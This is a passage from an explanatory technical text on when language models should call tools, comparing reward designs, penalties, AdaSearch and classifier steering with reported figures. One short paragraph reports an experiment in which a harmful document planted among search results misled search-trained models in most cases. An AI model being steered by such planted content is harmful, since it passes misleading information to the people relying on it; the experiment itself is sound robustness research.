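This is highest at $x = 1$, so the best policy under an outcome-only reward is to call the tool every time. A hundred calls then produce one more right answer. At the earlier estimate of $0.026 for a web search with Claude Sonnet 5.5, that answer costs $2.60, but the reward doesn't include the cost.

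In practice, such a small difference would be hard to detect during training. Distinguishing 90% from 91% with reasonable confidence would take about 7,000 attempts of each kind, and these methods typically make between 5 and 32 attempts per question. The habit of searching probably spreads from other questions. When a search turns a wrong answer about an obscure film into a right one, training makes searching more likely in general. On easy questions, where searching is useless but harmless, the reward doesn't discourage it.

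### What a penalty for each call does

The obvious remedy is to charge for calls. In one common form, a right answer after $n$ calls earns $1 - cn$ and a wrong answer earns nothing. If $p$ is again the chance of being right from memory and $q$ the chance after one call, calling pays when

$$q(1-c) > p$$

With $q = 0.91$, the penalty changes the best policy as follows.

| Penalty per call | Answer from memory if the chance of being right is above |
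|---|---|
| 0 | 91% |
| 0.05 | 86% |
| 0.25 | 68% |
| 0.50 | 46% |

A penalty of 0.05 is enough to stop the needless calls in the example. At 0.50, the model answers from memory even when it has only a 50% chance of being right and the tool would raise that chance to 91%. The penalty should therefore reflect the resources a call uses relative to the value of a right answer, and a right answer is worth much more for a drug dose than for a trivia question.

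Lin and colleagues tried this reward on Qwen2.5-3B. Without a penalty, the model averaged 1.64 searches per question and answered 38.1% correctly. A penalty of 0.05 cut searches to 0.77 per question but lowered accuracy to 33.2%. With a penalty of 0.25, searches fell to 0.67 and accuracy to 32.1%. When the model trained with the smallest penalty did not search, it was right only 36% of the time. On a set of questions that nobody can answer, it did not search 57% of the time.

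The size of the penalty only partly explains these losses. With a penalty of 0.05 per search, the penalised model earned an average reward of about 0.32, while the model that searched freely would have earned about 0.35. Training had therefore settled on a policy that was worse even by the reward it was trained on. With a penalty of 0.25, the penalised model earned about 0.27 and the model that searched freely would have earned about 0.22, so at that level the reward itself favours too few searches.

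The failure at 0.05 may have come from penalizing searches too early in training. A model that has not yet learned to search well gains little from searching, so even a small penalty can teach it to stop before it has had enough practice.

### Overuse in mathematics

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of why models call tools needlessly. The researchers gave models a Python interpreter and problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions.

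The models averaged about 0.9 tool calls per problem even on GSM8K problems that they solved at least half the time without tools. Access to the interpreter lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on these problems from 98.0% to 86.5%, but raised it from 11.9% to 62.9% on problems it usually failed. Part of that rise may be an artefact. The researchers sorted the problems by the same unaided scores that they used as the baseline, so some problems would have looked hard only because the model happened to fail them.

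Zeng and colleagues measured more precisely what a model could do alone by having it attempt each problem 1,024 times without tools and recording the share of right answers. They then let it try each problem eight times with the interpreter. If a model's calls reflected its abilities, it would make fewer of them on problems it solved more often alone, but they found no consistent relation. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved more than 90% of the time without tools, yet it often made none on problems it solved less than 20% of the time.

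They tested two explanations. The first is that models misjudge what they can do. To correct this, the researchers used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely relative to the other. Both responses in each pair solved the same GSM8K problem, but the preferred one used very few tool calls and the other used many.

This cut ReTool-32B's calls by 82.8% and raised its average accuracy by 3 points. Earlier reinforcement learning had left that model making about three calls per problem. For Qwen3-8B, which had no such training, calls fell by only 22.7% and average accuracy rose by 1 point. The averages mostly reflect the easier problems. On the 2024 competition problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 43.3% to 33.3%, though that set has only 30 problems.

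The second explanation is the outcome-only reward. During reinforcement learning with it, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's calls per problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8. Zeng and colleagues then continued training with a balanced reward. Among 32 attempts at a problem, a correct solution with the fewest calls earned full marks, and other correct solutions lost 0.05 for each call.

| Model and reward | Calls per problem | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
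|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, outcome only | 5.1 | 92.3% | 40.0% | 23.3% |
| 7B, balanced | 1.7 | 92.4% | 35.8% | 24.2% |
| 32B, outcome only | 2.8 | 94.1% | 56.9% | 54.7% |
| 32B, balanced | 1.1 | 94.9% | 59.2% | 53.3% |

Tool calls fell by 66.7% for the 7B model and 60.7% for the 32B model, with little change in average accuracy. The search model lost 5 points under the same penalty of 0.05 per call. One difference is that the 7B and 32B models had already learned to use their tool before the penalty began, which fits the idea that timing matters. Another is that a model can often replace a calculation in Python with careful reasoning.

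Cutting tool calls by 60–80% in mathematics does not show that a pharmacy assistant could safely skip as many searches, because a model that has never seen the December shortage list cannot work it out by reasoning. The measure of knowledge also works poorly for facts that change. A model that gives last spring's list in all 1,024 attempts would look knowledgeable if the answer key were equally old.

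The argument about rewards still applies, because it doesn't depend on what the tool does, and Search-R1's constant searching is an example. But training a model to prefer fewer calls is safe only if the pairs include questions that need a lookup.

### Judging first, answering second

A reward with a penalty uses one number to train a model both to decide when to search and to search well. When a rollout fails, the reward doesn't show whether the model should have searched or whether it searched badly. AdaSearch trains the two abilities separately.

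1. **Answering.** The model practises each question under two instructions, one that allows searching and one that tells it to rely on memory. The reward in both cases is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
2. **Labelling.** The trained model answers each question several times from memory. If at least half the answers are right, the label is "yes", meaning that its knowledge is sufficient. Otherwise it is "no".
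3. **Judging.** The model learns to reason about whether it knows enough and then to state "yes" or "no", with a reward for matching the label.

When the model is in use, it first judges the question, and software then gives it the matching instruction. Lin and colleagues compared this with other rewards on Qwen2.5-3B. One alternative gave a bonus for searching only on questions the original model had usually got wrong. Another, IKEA, gave right answers a larger bonus if they took fewer searches, and gave wrong answers a small reward if the model had searched.

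| Training | Right answers | Searches per question | Right when it did not search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only, as in Search-R1 | 38.1% | 1.64 | Almost always searched |
| Penalty of 0.05 per search | 33.2% | 0.77 | 36.1% |
| Bonus for the right decision | 34.1% | 1.00 | 42.0% |
| IKEA | 35.3% | 0.88 | 45.0% |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 1.08 | 45.1% |

AdaSearch made the best decisions and came closest to the accuracy of constant searching, with 34% fewer searches. It also cut the average delay by 20%, even though the judgement adds a step. Results were similar with Llama 3.2 3B, which got 39.0% right using AdaSearch and 40.7% with constant searching.

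Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the value of a right answer. AdaSearch saved 0.56 searches per question and lost 2.1 percentage points of accuracy, or about one right answer for every 27 searches saved. At $0.026 per search, those 27 searches cost about $0.70. If a right answer is worth more than that, as it surely is to a pharmacist, constant searching is the better choice on these figures. A larger model with more trained-in knowledge would probably lose fewer right answers, but the experiments didn't test models above 7 billion parameters.

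More worryingly, the last column of the table shows that AdaSearch's model was wrong more than half the time when it judged that it could answer from memory. Some of these answers may have been marked wrong only because their wording did not match exactly. Requiring 90% of the practice answers to be right, instead of half, raised the share of correct answers from memory from 45.1% to 55.9%. The model then made 1.21 searches per question, and its overall accuracy rose to 36.8%. A hospital would want a strict threshold like this one and would have to accept smaller savings.

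Searching less can also reduce the risk that a harmful document misleads the model, which the accuracy figures don't measure. When Lin and colleagues planted such a document among the search results, it misled the constantly searching model in 91.7% of cases and AdaSearch's model in 76.7%, mainly because AdaSearch's model searched less often.

### Starting the reply for the model

AdaSearch asks a model to state its judgement in words. In the method of Sun and colleagues, described earlier, a classifier instead predicts from the model's internal state whether it needs a tool, and software starts the reply with a sentence that matches the prediction. The model writes the rest of the reply and can still ignore the suggestion.

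The classifier is linear and was trained on 900 tasks, each labelled by whether the model failed without tools. It adds less than a millisecond per question. A developer can adjust its threshold to make fewer tool calls or protect accuracy, without retraining anything.

The method mostly removed calls where they were least needed. On easy tasks, it removed 0.66 calls per task and lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. On hard tasks, it removed only 0.24 calls per task and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. Accuracy fell most on tasks of medium difficulty, by 3.4 points. On Search-o1, a more realistic test in which a model searches for information over several steps, the method cut searches by up to 56% without lowering accuracy.

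Other ways of influencing the same models worked less well. When Sun and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting, its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. It often wrote that it would call a tool and then failed to produce a valid request. Fine-tuning on up to 6,000 examples did not reliably reduce tool calls. The opening sentence only partly worked on Llama models until the researchers also forced the format of the reply.

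Classifiers that predict when a model needs help, including this one, work best when the tool can supply what the model lacks. In this benchmark, the tool could mostly do that on the hard tasks.

### When the answer is missing from the search engine

Methods that learn from live searches depend on what those searches can find. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) checked the 2018 Wikipedia collection that Search-R1, AdaSearch and many similar projects use. The collection lacked 295,331 documents that three popular question sets cite as evidence. Of the 9,000 questions in the paper's own training set, 3,321 depended on at least one missing document.

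Such questions can harm training when the model gets them right on some attempts and wrong on others. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing from the question. With Search-R1's method, the model answered 1,697 of these questions correctly at least once, probably by guessing or from memory. It got 831 of them right on every attempt, but the other 866, nearly 10% of the training set, had both right and wrong attempts. On those, training reinforced whatever searches happened to precede a lucky guess.

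Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents and retrained Qwen3-8B with four algorithms. Under the same test conditions, all four models scored 2 to 6 points higher than those trained on the incomplete collection. When the researchers instead removed the unanswerable questions from training, scores with the two collections differed by about 1 point or less, which indicates that the missing documents had caused the gap.

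They conclude that the collection matters more than the algorithm, which slightly overstates the evidence. The two effects are similar in size, since the best and worst algorithms were 4.9 points apart with the complete collection, although three of the four were within 2.3 points of one another.

The simplest algorithm, which rewards only the final answer, did best in three of five combinations of model and request format. The others also rewarded individual steps, which changed how much the models searched. One that rewarded each search for making the right answer more likely led to an average of 2.99 searches per question, compared with 1.72 for the simplest algorithm, and to slightly lower accuracy. Rewarding individual steps can therefore cause a new kind of overuse.

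A hospital that wants to train its own assistant should first check that its document store contains the answers to the training questions. If the herbal interaction reports are missing, training will sometimes reward the model for searching, finding nothing and guessing correctly. Zhao and colleagues tested only fixed local collections. Searching the live web would add other problems, such as pages that change between attempts.

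### New tools and newer facts

Teaching a model when to call a tool is more useful if its decisions are still good after the tools change, and there is some evidence that they can be. Sun and colleagues found that their classifier worked on tasks and tools it had not seen, as long as the new tasks tested the same kind of ability as the training tasks, such as recalling facts. Lin and colleagues also report good results with a different search engine, but they retrained the model with that engine, so their test does not show that a trained model can switch engines without retraining.

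A model's judgement about whether it needs to look something up should remain valid when the tool changes, because a new tool does not alter what the model knows. But a model that learned when to search using a poor search engine may search too little when given a good one.

Developers can also give the model written instructions on when to use a new tool, as in the OpenAI and Anthropic guidance mentioned earlier. Broad instructions have little effect, at least on open models with up to 70 billion parameters. When Sun and colleagues told such models to use tools "only if necessary", the number of calls barely changed. A hospital could give its assistant a more specific instruction, such as to query the shortage database for every question about current supply, even if the model learned a list of shortages in training.

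Methods that learn from a model's past success have more trouble with facts that change. Suppose AdaSearch's labelling step had included a question about the amoxicillin shortage in the spring, when the model's answer was correct. The label would have been "yes", and the model would have learned to answer from memory. After the shortage ended, it would still rate its knowledge as sufficient.

This problem affects SMART's labels less, because they depend partly on whether a kind of fact changes quickly. A model that has learned to look up every question about supply will do so in December as well as in April, whatever it remembers. The good results on MINTQA suggest that such a rule can extend to new facts, although searching once per question by habit would also have helped there.
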